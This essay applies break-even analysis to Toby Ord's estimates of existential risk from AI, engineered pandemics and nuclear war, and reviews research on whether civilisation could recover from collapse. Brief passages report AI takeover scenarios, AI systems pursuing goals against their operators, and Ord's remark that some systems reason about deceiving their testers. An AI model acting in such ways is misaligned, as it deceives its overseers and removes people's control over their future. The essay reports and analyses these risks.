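# How much would have to change for nuclear war or engineered pandemics to match AI as an existential risk

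## The published estimates and the two factors inside them

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's entire long-term future, which is a narrower idea than a threat to a very large number of people. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each such threat, from asteroid impacts to artificial intelligence (AI), would ruin that future within the next hundred years. He ranked AI first among the threats he named, engineered pandemics some way below it, and nuclear war far below both.

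Each of these existential risk estimates is the product of two probabilities. The hazard probability (h) is the chance that the disaster happens. The non-recovery probability (c) is the chance that, if it happens, humanity dies out or never regains its potential. Someone could accept Ord's view of how likely nuclear war is but reject his view of what would follow, and that disagreement might change the ranking.

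### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted from his book in MichaelA, 2020, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). Such a catastrophe can take three forms: extinction; an unrecoverable collapse, in which some people survive but civilisation never returns; and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible state with no way out. A permanent loss of control over the future, to AI systems or to a dictator, fits best under dystopia.

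In *#72*, an episode of the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) that by collapse he means a world with no civilisation anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago. A fall to pre-industrial life would not qualify, although he mentioned that other researchers worry more about that milder level. On his account, even total collapse is existential only if the survivors are more likely to die out than to recover, which means regaining civilisation and the prospects humanity had before.

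A disaster can therefore kill billions of people without being existential. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war fills the upper atmosphere with soot, the Earth darkens and cools, harvests fail across the northern hemisphere for years and most of the world's population starves. New Zealand, an unlikely target, still has its coast and fishing fleet. Ord remarked that New Zealanders might be unable to get new microprocessors from China, but that he could not see why their society would fall apart. If their descendants eventually resettle the other continents, the war is the worst event in history but has not destroyed humanity's potential, so it counts towards h but not towards the existential total.

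Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the deaths. If an asteroid were on its way, he would date the catastrophe to the last day when anyone could have launched a deflection mission or begun to stockpile food. His figures for the next hundred years therefore include slow disasters whose worst effects arrive later, as long as humanity loses its last chance to act within the century.

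### The figures and the caveats

Ord gave unaligned AI, meaning roughly AI whose goals differ from human values, a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics 1 in 10,000, and asteroids or comets 1 in a million. His total, which also covers other risks and a 1 in 30 allowance for unforeseen dangers, was about 1 in 6.

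That total assumes humanity will respond to the risks. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would say about 1 in 3 for business as usual, and that he halved it to account for that response. He singled out AI and engineered pandemics as the threats where near misses and visible progress would probably prompt people to act. The published figures for those two therefore already include some optimism about prevention, and a reader who expects governments to ignore the warnings would have reason to put both higher.

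He also explained where the numbers came from. Where science offered a figure, such as the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth, he reported it in the main text. He kept the table of risks separate because it gives his personal judgement. He did not think his chapters would compel readers to arrive at the same values, but he felt it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these dangers and call them "serious" without revealing whether he meant one in a million or one in ten.

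In the table's caption, Ord adds that the estimates should convey the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". MichaelA found this surprisingly confident given the subject and wondered whether a factor of 10 or 50 might be more accurate. A commenter on the same post offered a more mundane explanation: if Ord rounded to the nearest power of ten, any estimate more than a factor of about 3.16 (the square root of 10) away would have rounded to a different power. This explanation works for 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 but fits the pandemic figure less well, because 1 in 30 is almost exactly halfway between two powers of ten on a log scale, so Ord must have rounded more finely there.

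Informed people disagree by more than a factor of 3. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for significantly lower risks from both engineered pandemics and AI. In the forum discussion of a later talk by Ord, *The Precipice Revisited*, a commenter named Vasco put the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 6 in a trillion per year, about 843,000 times lower than the annual existential risk he attributed to Ord. Another participant objected that nobody can be that sure of a model, since giving even a little weight to more pessimistic models would raise the average enormously. This is a good reason to doubt the extreme figure, but it does little to support 1 in 1,000 in particular.

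Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an estimate of 2% for the AI risk would not be very different from his own 10%, because little evidence is needed to shift an estimate by a factor of five in so uncertain an area, and the sensible actions would be much the same. This is probably right for deciding whether to take AI seriously, but the difference matters for ranking the threats, since 2% is below the 3.3% he gave engineered pandemics.

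### How Ord divided two of the three

The book's table gives only one probability for each risk, so it does not show what a reader would have to believe about each factor. In the interview, Ord broke two of these probabilities into their factors.

| Risk | Figure for the next 100 years | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 50%: someone creates systems more intelligent than humanity | 20%: humanity then loses control of its future |
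| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | no split given | no split given |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 5%: a full-scale nuclear war | 2%: the war ends human potential |

The nuclear estimate splits exactly into h × c. A 5% chance of full-scale war, multiplied by a 2% chance that such a war ends human potential, gives 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Ord had expected a higher figure when he began his research. He lowered it mostly because of the second factor, and in particular because of the scientists who now study nuclear winter (the cooling that soot from burning cities would cause). They say they do not really see how it would lead to extinction, even though one would expect them to hold the most alarming views. Carl Sagan, who helped develop the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s, did think extinction was possible.

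Ord chose 2% rather than something close to zero because he worried about effects that nobody has modelled. Nobody proposed nuclear winter until 38 years into the nuclear age, so there may be other mechanisms still to find. A future arms race could also produce arsenals many times larger than today's. The 2% is therefore mainly an allowance for ignorance, and no simulation produced it.

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI also splits into two factors, but with a different structure. He put the chance that someone creates systems more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, which he said matched both the typical view of AI experts and surveys of the public. He then gave humanity an 80% chance of getting through that transition still in charge of its future. That leaves a 20% chance of failure, and half of 20% is 1 in 10. He said he could not see how to justify much more than 80%, because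 the people who work on aligning AI with human values find the problem extremely difficult and are not that hopeful about it.

A nuclear war is terrible whatever follows, but building a very intelligent machine, the first factor in the AI estimate, might turn out well, and on Ord's numbers it usually does. All the damage falls within the 20%, which combines the chance that AI systems take control away from humanity with the chance that humanity never gets it back. The latter is the AI permanence factor, q, the counterpart of c for a nuclear war. It can't be calculated from Ord's split, because his 10% is compatible with either a 10% chance of a takeover that is certain to be permanent or a 20% chance of a takeover that humanity has even odds of reversing.

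In the interview, Ord does not split the estimate for engineered pandemics into two factors. When Koehler asked why it was so much higher than the one for natural pandemics (the ratio is over 300), he gave qualitative reasons. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and killing the host is at most a side effect, whereas someone may design a weapon to kill as many people as possible. He guessed that over the century more of the risk would come from individuals or small groups who want to kill everyone than from states whose biological warfare goes wrong. Such groups are weak now, but within a few years students can use techniques that once needed a Nobel prizewinner, so more people could misuse them.

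None of this determines either factor. A 1 in 30 risk could be a 1 in 3 chance of a terrible engineered pandemic with a 10% chance that humanity never recovers, or a much rarer event from which humanity would almost certainly never recover. Ord also admitted that he had held back "quite a lot" on the worst possibilities, because publishing a list of them could help someone carry them out. That is a respectable reason, but outsiders can't reconstruct his estimate without those details.

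### An AI catastrophe with survivors

Ord's 1 in 10 is his estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. Wiblin introduced the whole table as a list of chances of human extinction, and the interviewers used "extinction" and "existential" interchangeably more than once. Ord corrected this when the conversation reached AI, saying he was not claiming that AI is an extinction risk. Even a system that had gone badly wrong might keep humans around, he said, since they are possibly the most interesting thing within its reach. It would control them and use them to pursue whatever goal it had, regardless of what they wanted. He counted that as an existential catastrophe because humanity's future would be "radically curtailed" however many people were still alive.

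The AI and nuclear figures therefore depend on different questions. For Ord, whether a nuclear war would be final depends on food, climate and whether the survivors can rebuild. With AI, the question is whether people who may be well fed can ever regain the power to decide things for themselves. Evidence on the first question helps very little in answering the second.

What the AI figure includes is less clear than one would like. MichaelA lists several ways in which AI could ruin the future:

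- A system pursues goals of its own against the wishes of its operators.
- A system tries to do as its operators ask and makes a catastrophic mistake.
- A system faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry owner.
- A system delivers what people believe they value, and they turn out to be wrong about it.
- A system with no goals of its own upsets something else, such as the stability of nuclear deterrence.

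The book concentrates on the first, and mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as "other threats". MichaelA could not tell whether the 1 in 10 estimate includes these. If it does not, and they are more than negligible, Ord's total for AI should be higher than 1 in 10, which would widen the gap between AI and the other two risks.

### What Ord has changed since 2020

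In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord repeated his estimates of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. He declined to replace them because they were rounded and "none of them have moved that far". He said nuclear risk had gone up, and called the picture on pandemics and AI mixed, with many changes and no clear overall direction.

The nuclear change affects both factors. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, which raises h. New START, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had two years left and could not be extended again, and Ord thought stockpiles would most likely start growing after decades of decline. Larger arsenals matter for c, because one of his reasons for a low figure in the book was that no known scientific pathway led from a war with current arsenals to extinction.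 The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field. Ord's estimate could have doubled without changing the published figure, because a nuclear risk of 1 in 500 would still round to 1 in 1,000 on a scale of powers of ten.

On pandemics, Ord thought the response to Covid was feeble and spending on defence against future outbreaks was weak, but he also noted that vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten. He expected new methods of detecting pathogens and cleaning indoor air to help, but he also expected language models to make it easier for bad actors to learn how to engineer a pathogen. He named gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more deadly or more transmissible in order to study it, as one of the sources of risk that had most concerned him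 in the book. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 interview, where he said he did not think much of the risk came from it. He may have put more emphasis on it after Covid, which he considered a plausible laboratory leak, but his estimate stayed at 1 in 30.

Ord's verdict on AI was mixed, and part of it was good news. The systems he had worried about in the book learned to win games by trial and error and behaved as agents with aims. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn by predicting human text and are not inherently agents. He thought this change was a big deal, but he also saw a worsening race between the largest technology companies, partly offset by better governance.

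Some of that good news no longer held by November 2025, when Ord gave the podcast interview *#131 Toby Ord* (2025). Developers had by then added trial-and-error training to the language models, and he described the results as more like agents again, with some systems reasoning about how to deceive their testers. In the book he had called the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk, but now he said it was "certainly less speculative". He also said that AI posed the most risk at the moment, especially for this decade, and that he did not know what the biggest risk would be in seventy years. He gave no new probability, so the interview supports his original ranking but does not update his 1 in 10 estimate.

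## How a break-even value is calculated

Nobody can measure the chance that humanity would fail to recover from a nuclear war. Officials who assess public policy face a milder version of this problem when they can't price a proposal's benefit. Break-even analysis is one way to proceed without guessing the missing number. The analyst works out what the number would have to be to change the conclusion, then judges whether that value is plausible.

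### Break-even analysis in public policy

The name comes from business, where the break-even point is the volume of sales at which revenue covers costs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains the policy version with the example of a regulation that protects rivers and streams at a cost of $105 million a year. Nobody knows exactly what the cleaner water is worth, but the benefits cover the cost only if it is worth at least $105 million a year. If ten million households benefit, officials need only decide whether cleaner water is worth about $10.50 a year to each of them, which is much easier than estimating its value from scratch.

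The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that financial regulators should quantify what they can, admit what they can't, and use a framework rooted in break-even analysis to decide whether to go ahead. He was responding to courts that seem to require a high degree of quantification even if any estimate would be speculative, "perhaps preposterously so". *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a Legal Planet blog post that adapts one of his examples, presents the method more modestly, as a way for analysts to help the president and his appointees, who make the final decision.

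In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommends the technique under the name of threshold analysis. OMB reviews federal regulations for the White House, and the recommendation is in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis. OMB replaced the 2003 text of the circular with a much-revised one in November 2023. In *Executive Order 14192* (2025), President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 text, and it did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025).

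The UK government's current guidance, the *Green Book* (updated 5 February 2026), calls a break-even value a switching value. It is the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. The analyst finds it by starting from a changed result and working back to the assumption that would produce it, whereas in ordinary sensitivity analysis the analyst changes an assumption and looks at what happens to the result.

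Officials might use a switching value to find out when their preferred option becomes less attractive than another on the shortlist. Comparing existential risks poses the same problem. For benefits that have no price, the guidance also requires officials to explain whether the calculated value is likely, given past evidence. That step matters just as much here, because calculating a break-even value does not show that the true value is close to it.

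### The formulas and the ceiling

Let R be the existential risk from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and A the existential risk from AI. R is the hazard probability multiplied by the non-recovery probability:

R = h × c

To find the break-even value of c, hold h and A fixed and ask when the two risks are equal. That happens when h × c = A, and dividing both sides by h gives:

break-even c = A ÷ h

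For AI, let d be the chance that AI systems disempower humanity. With q as the permanence factor, A = d × q. The AI risk falls to the level of its rival when d × q = R, and dividing by d gives:

break-even q = R ÷ d

Readers who think Ord is too hopeful about the survivors of a nuclear winter need the formula for c, while those who think humanity could win back control from AI systems need the formula for q.

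Unlike in the river example, a break-even value may not exist in these cases. Clean water could in principle be worth any sum, so there is always some value at which the regulation pays for itself, but c is a probability and cannot exceed 100%. If c reaches 100%, every such disaster is final and R equals h, so the existential risk cannot exceed the hazard probability.

If h is smaller than A, the break-even c is above 100%, so the rival ranks below AI even if recovery is impossible. Ranking it above AI would require a higher estimate of h or a lower estimate of A. Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance and puts the risk from AI at 10%, so on his figures nuclear war can't match AI.

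Nothing similar keeps AI ranked first. Its permanence factor, q, can fall to zero, so as long as the rival risk is above zero, some value of q makes the two risks equal, though that value may be too low to be plausible.

### The gap ratio

The gap ratio is the larger risk divided by the smaller, or A ÷ R when AI is the larger risk. On Ord's figures, it is 3 for engineered pandemics (1 in 10 for AI against 1 in 30) and 100 for nuclear war (1 in 10 against 1 in 1,000).

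The ratio of the break-even value to the current value is convenient because it does not depend on how anyone splits a risk into factors. The current value of c is R ÷ h and the break-even value is A ÷ h, so dividing the second by the first cancels h and leaves A ÷ R. Ord never said what non-recovery probability he had in mind for engineered pandemics, but it would have to triple for them to match AI. Similarly, whatever value of q lies behind his 1 in 10 for AI would have to fall to a third of its current level for AI to match pandemics, and to a hundredth for AI to match nuclear war.

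Under the ceiling test, a probability can triple only if it starts at one third or less, and it can grow a hundredfold only if it starts at 1% or less. Ord's 2% for nuclear war is too high to rise that much. One slightly perverse result is that, for a given total risk, someone who already thinks humanity would usually not recover from the disaster has less room to raise its ranking by becoming more pessimistic about recovery.

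A reader may also doubt both factors at once. Suppose c is really k times higher than the published estimate implies, and q is m times lower. The rival risk becomes k × R and the AI risk becomes A ÷ m, so the order changes when

k × R > A ÷ m

Multiplying both sides by m and dividing by R gives

k × m > A ÷ R

The product of the two shifts therefore has to exceed the gap ratio. If the shifts are equal, each must exceed the square root of that ratio, which is about 1.7 for pandemics and 10 for nuclear war. In the nuclear case, c would rise from 2% to 20% and the AI risk would fall from 10% to 1%, which would make the nuclear and AI risks equal at 1%. Shifts of 1.7 are within the factor of 3 that Ord allowed for error, but shifts of 10 are far outside it.

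The limit of 100% still applies when both factors change. Ord's 2% can grow at most fiftyfold, so even a reader who is certain that full-scale nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe would still have to lower the estimate of AI risk by more than half for nuclear war to become the greater risk.

For the risks to match, the reader must become more pessimistic about recovery from a war or a pandemic and more optimistic about recovery from a loss of control to AI. Someone can consistently hold both views, since the two recoveries depend on different things, but general pessimism about human resilience does not lead to both. If such pessimism tripled c and raised q by half, the rival risk would gain only a factor of 2 on AI, which is not enough to close even the pandemic gap.

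### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A certain kind of war has a 20% chance of happening this century and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so its existential risk is 2%. AI systems have a 10% chance of disempowering humanity and an 80% chance of doing so permanently if they do, so the existential risk from AI is 8%. The gap ratio is the AI risk divided by the war risk, 8 ÷ 2, or 4.

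The war passes the ceiling test because 20% is more than 8%. Its break-even c is 8% ÷ 20% = 40%, and the break-even q for AI is 2% ÷ 10% = 20%. If c and q change by the same factor, that factor is the square root of 4, so c doubles and q halves.

| What changes | c | War risk (20% × c) | q | AI risk (10% × q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 2% | 80% | 8% |
| Only c | 40% | 8% | 80% | 8% |
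| Only q | 10% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Both, by a factor of 2 | 20% | 4% | 40% | 4% |

Now suppose the war is much rarer but much worse, with a 4% chance of happening and a 50% chance of being final if it does. The existential risk is still 2% and the gap ratio is still 4, but the break-even c is now 8% ÷ 4%, or 200%. Even certainty that the war would be final raises its existential risk only to 4%, so the AI estimate would also have to halve for the two to match. New evidence about recovery can therefore change the estimates for two disasters by quite different amounts, even when both start with the same existential risk.

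### Changing the definition of the disaster

Suppose the 20% was the chance of a war that kills at least a billion people, and another analyst counts any war that kills at least 100 million. The wider category also includes less severe wars, so h rises, say to 40%. If the extra wars never cause an existential catastrophe, the existential risk is still 2%. The current c becomes 2% ÷ 40%, or 5%, and the break-even c becomes 8% ÷ 40%, or 20%.

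Under either definition, c must quadruple, because the gap ratio is still 4. A break-even value of 20% is therefore no easier to reach here than one of 40%, although it sounds easier. Readers can learn very little from a break-even value unless it is quoted with the current value and the definition.

Mixing definitions is worse because it changes the risk estimate itself. If an analyst multiplies the 40% hazard from one study by the 10% non-recovery probability from another, without noticing that the second study considered only the billion-death wars, the result will be a 4% risk, twice the true figure.

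The ceiling depends on the definition, so a disaster can fail the test under a narrow one and pass it under a wide one. If the rare war, with its 4% hazard, is put into a wider category with a hazard of 40%, the break-even c drops from 200% to 20%. The wider category can pass the test, but only if some of the milder wars are final too. The worst wars can supply at most 4 of the 8 percentage points needed, even if every one of them is final. The other 4 points must come from the milder wars, which make up the remaining 36% of the hazard, so about 11% of those would have to be final. Passing the test therefore depends on a claim about the milder wars, from which recovery is presumably easier.

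### Estimates for different periods

Ord's figures cover a hundred years, but other forecasts may give a chance per year or a chance by a certain date. Before comparing them, the analyst has to convert them to the same period. If the chance of a disaster is p in every year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance P of at least one disaster in that time is whatever is left:

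P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula, rearranged, turns a figure for a long period into an annual one:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

When a risk is small, you can convert between its annual and century values by multiplying or dividing by a hundred, so 5% a century is about 0.05% a year. This approximation is poor for larger risks. For example, a 1% annual chance comes to 63% over a century, but multiplying by a hundred would give 100%.

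The non-recovery probability, c, needs no such conversion because it already assumes that the disaster has happened. Repeated disasters add a small complication, since humanity might recover from the first but not the second. With a 1% annual hazard and a c of 10%, multiplying the 63% chance of a disaster within a century by 10% gives an existential risk of 6.3% a century. Converting the annual existential risk of 0.1% gives 9.5% instead, because that method also counts later disasters. At Ord's 5% for nuclear war, the two methods differ by only about a fortieth, which is too little to matter.

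The assumption of a constant annual chance matters much more, and it can decide the ranking on its own. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 25 years, and another gives a rival disaster 4% over a century. If the AI risk continues at the same rate for the full century, it comes to 7.8%, nearly twice the rival's 4%. But the rate may not be steady, as Ord implied in 2025 when he singled out this decade. If the danger comes mainly from the arrival of very capable AI systems within those 25 years, and little remains afterwards, the AI risk for the whole century is still close to 2%, below the rival's 4%.

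## How likely recovery is after a global collapse

Very few people have studied whether the survivors of a global collapse could rebuild. 80,000 Hours remarked in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their country probably no longer exists. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9%, while others see a 90% chance that humanity would not recover. Estimates of the chance of failure therefore range from 0.1% to 90%, a 900-fold difference. Ord had little information to help him choose between these views, and his book makes no claim about whether recovery is likely.

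Both figures assume that civilisation has already collapsed. The non-recovery probability, c, assumes only that the war or pandemic has happened, and neither would necessarily cause a collapse. So c equals the chance that the disaster causes a collapse times the chance that the survivors fail to recover, plus the chance that the disaster kills everyone outright. Someone who thinks 90% of collapses are permanent can therefore still accept Ord's 2% for nuclear war, provided that only about one full-scale war in 45 leads to a collapse.

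### Three levels of loss

A catastrophe might kill a large share of humanity but leave industry running somewhere. It might end industry everywhere but leave farms, towns and writing, much like the world of 1500. Or it might end civilisation, leaving survivors to live by foraging or simple farming, without cities, states or written law.

Ord sets his threshold at the loss of all civilisation. He considers this the most salient level, but he was not sure it was the right choice. He told Wiblin and colleagues that smaller collapses might be so much more likely that they pose the greater danger, even though humanity would recover from them more easily.

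As an invented example, suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of ending civilisation everywhere, and the survivors then have a 50% chance of never rebuilding. This adds half a percentage point to c. If the disaster also has a 20% chance of ending industry but not civilisation, with a 5% chance that the loss is permanent, that adds another full point. An analyst who considered only the end of civilisation would miss two thirds of the 1.5-point total.

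Which history is relevant also depends on the choice of level. Historians who write about the collapse of civilisations usually mean the collapse of a single state or dynasty. When the western Roman Empire broke up, the eastern empire carried on and China was unaffected. Ord could not see why the lifespans of such civilisations would tell us anything about a global collapse.

### When industry survives somewhere

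The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and Ord pointed out that it did not cause even a regional collapse of civilisation. This is good evidence that a society can survive enormous losses, but weaker evidence that a modern economy could, because most medieval Europeans lived off local farming and did not depend on factories on other continents.

Hiroshima is a more modern case, though a much smaller one. According to the end notes of the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, estimates of the city's population before the atomic bomb range from 255,000 to 343,000, and by 1955 the population had reached 357,000. MacAskill says he chose examples of strikingly fast recovery, and that photographs taken years after the war still show large parts of the city in ruins. Hiroshima also had the rest of Japan to help it, whereas after a global catastrophe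 there might be no undamaged country nearby to send help.

Experts disagree about how much loss the modern economy could absorb. Luisa Rodriguez, who researched collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, considered a catastrophe that kills half the world's people but damages neither infrastructure nor climate. She defined a collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, transport and government, failing at the same time for more than six months. Lewis Dartnell, the author of a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch, thinks that losing half the population, or even fewer people, would probably cause a collapse, because modern supply chains are efficient but fragile. Most of the experts Rodriguez interviewed thought systems might fail in some regions but that a worldwide failure was extremely unlikely. Rodriguez agreed, because four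 billion people would still be alive.

Food production is also very uneven. According to What We Owe The Future, Australia produces about six times as many calories as its people eat, and New Zealand about four times. Those totals include exports, animal feed and waste, and yields might fall after a disaster, but both countries start with a large margin.

### Whether enough people would survive

If critical systems failed everywhere, people would have to survive without them before they could rebuild. Rodriguez judged extinction within about a generation to be "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity died, and "very unlikely" if 90% died in a catastrophe that also wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate. She called it "fairly unlikely" even if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors,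 even without damage to the climate or infrastructure.

Rodriguez expects leftover food and goods to last the survivors of the mildest case between a year and a decade, which would give them time to learn to farm or fish. This might be optimistic, since well-equipped European explorers starved in the Arctic, Australia and Florida for lack of local people's skills. But between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she thinks at least a tenth of them would keep the land and supplies they need.

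Very few people have to survive for the species to continue. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, and even a smaller group would not necessarily die out. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

She also offered a toy calculation for a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of humanity and leaves eight million people. Suppose they live in n separate groups, and each group has a probability w of dying out. If one group's fate tells you nothing about another's, the chance that every group dies out is

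w × w × … × w = wⁿ

The table shows the results when w is 99%, which is far more pessimistic than Rodriguez herself.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | almost zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Only the bottom two rows give a high risk of extinction, and they assume a 99% chance that everyone in a city-sized population dies. Rodriguez does not find that plausible.

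The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the groups' fates are independent, and she acknowledges that it understates the risk if they are linked. A drought is local, but a long winter or a still-circulating pathogen could threaten many groups at once. If there is a 5% chance of a shock that no group can survive, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are.

All her conclusions about extinction are judgements, and the toy calculation only shows how pessimistic someone must be to reject them. She spent five to ten hours researching whether people could live without industrial food, water and power, using popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and expert interviews. Her results cover only part of the probability of non-recovery because they leave out unrecoverable dystopias and extinction after a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation.

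### Whether civilisation and industry would return

Civilisation arose independently more than five times in different parts of the world, which is probably the best historical evidence that it could recover from a total collapse. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this makes it very hard to believe the chance of its return is only 10%. Farming also began in several places at around the same time, soon after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that plants could be domesticated only in a stable, temperate climate, so this history is less reassuring about a catastrophe that ruins the climate for a very long time.

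The recovery of industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. Wiblin raised this with Ord, who agreed that a fall to a pre-industrial world deserved more discussion. A single case is weak evidence of how likely industrialisation is, since people in an industrial society would find at least one industrial revolution in their past however unlikely it was. The lack of other cases is also weak evidence that it was unlikely, because by the eighteenth century trade and travel spread new methods so quickly that Britain's example reached other countries before they could industrialise independently.

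Historians disagree about how close other societies came to industrialising before Britain did. Rodriguez's draft on technological stagnation describes one school that thinks a growing market was enough, so Rome or Song dynasty China could have industrialised many centuries earlier with better luck. Another thinks Britain needed a rare combination of coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture of innovation. What We Owe The Future adds that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were still not close to industrial technology. MacAskill nevertheless expects the survivors of a collapse to face fewer barriers, because knowledge of industrial processes would very likely survive.

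That knowledge is stored in many places. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in dry climates can last for centuries. Surviving examples of a technology may not be enough to recreate it. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for well over a thousand years without being able to make the material. Books also can't replace all practical skill. When rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia, its small population gradually lost its bone tools and stopped eating fish.

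### How Rodriguez calculated the chance of re-industrialising

Rodriguez tried to turn these considerations into probabilities. She assumed that industry has the same chance of returning each year. If history were re-run many times and half of the runs industrialised by the time Britain did, the average wait from the start of farming to industry would be about 10,000 years. If only a tenth did, a more pessimistic assumption, the average wait would be about 90,000 years.

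She then estimated how much faster a second attempt would be. Natural resources and leftover goods together would multiply the speed by 0.5 to 1.5, surviving knowledge by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, and inherited institutions and values by 5 to 10. A possible aversion to technology would multiply it by 0.9 to 1. Combined, these factors make the second attempt about 3 to 90 times faster, which cuts the wait to 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on her pessimistic one.

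Recovery then becomes a race against extinction. Let T be the average number of years that recovery takes and p the annual chance of extinction. If both can happen at any time, the chance that recovery comes first is

chance of recovery = 1 ÷ (1 + p × T)

Rodriguez's results fit this formula. For example, with a wait of 10,000 years and an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, p × T is about 0.71 and the chance of recovery is 58%.

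| How long recovery takes | Extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year | Extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the first time, from the first humans (about 300,000 years) | 4.5% | 74% |
| Farming returns quickly, industry as slowly as before | 58% | 99% |
| Best guess, with the speed-up | 81–99% | 99.6–99.99% |
| Pessimistic guess, with the speed-up | 32–93% | 97–99.9% |

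Her headline range of 97% to 99.99% comes from the bottom two rows of the right-hand column. Researchers inferred the 1 in 870,000, an upper bound on natural extinction risk, from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. The survival of *Homo sapiens* alone, for 200,000 years or more, implies an annual risk almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The 32% is therefore close to a worst case for natural threats. At 1 in 87,000, the same slow recovery would have about a 74% chance of success.

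Under Ord's test, a total collapse is existential if extinction is more likely than recovery, which is the case when the yearly extinction risk (p) times the average recovery time in years (T) is greater than 1. At an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, a collapse would be existential only if recovery took more than 870,000 years on average, nearly three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

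But the formula assumes that survivors face the same dangers as early humans. Koehler asked Ord about a version of this assumption, and Ord thought it was roughly right but said it depended on how the collapse happened, because survivors of extreme warming would live in a different world. The formula also assumes that recovery is always possible eventually. A permanent obstacle, such as a climate in which farming fails, would prevent recovery however long the survivors lasted.

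The speed-up depends heavily on Rodriguez's multiplier of 5 to 10 for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without it, the speed-up ranges from about 0.5 to 9, and at the low end a second industrial revolution might take twice as long as the first. These percentages come from a model, but several of its most important inputs are her own guesses.

She wrote the draft between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder and temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She gave no revised probability, but the 97% to 99.99% range is more optimistic than her view at publication.

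### Whether enough coal remains

Coal powered the first industrial revolution, and people have already burned much of what was easiest to reach. Dartnell has argued that industrialising without coal would be very difficult at best. Enough probably remains for at least one more attempt at industrialising. According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, the world's remaining surface coal, which needs no deep mines, held 7,800 exajoules of energy as of 2010. Humanity used about 7,400 exajoules from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. A single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, more than half of all the energy the world used between 1800 and 1850.

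Charcoal, made from wood, could replace some of the coal. Rodriguez notes that it burns hotter than coal and is renewable, though it became less popular because timber was harder to obtain. Sulphur would also be harder to find, since miners have taken most of the accessible volcanic deposits, but survivors who knew enough chemistry could extract it from pyrite. Scrap metal, however, would be easier to use than ore. She guessed that leftover goods would more than make up for the lost resources, but her range of 0.5 to 1.5 includes the possibility that they would not.

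People who cite MacAskill's book say he gave a 95% chance of recovery with accessible coal and 90% without it, and they call these quick estimates. The numbers are judgements, unlike the measured coal reserves. On these estimates, lacking accessible coal doubles the chance of failure from 5% to 10%, which would double the contribution of collapse to existential risk.

MacAskill uses the possibility of a collapse as one reason to leave fossil fuels in the ground. In her 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, Clover expected many readers to find this absurd, or at least too abstract, even if they already supported decarbonisation. The argument also implies that the chance of recovery depends on when the collapse happens, because each decade of heavy mining leaves less coal for the survivors.

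### Repeated collapses

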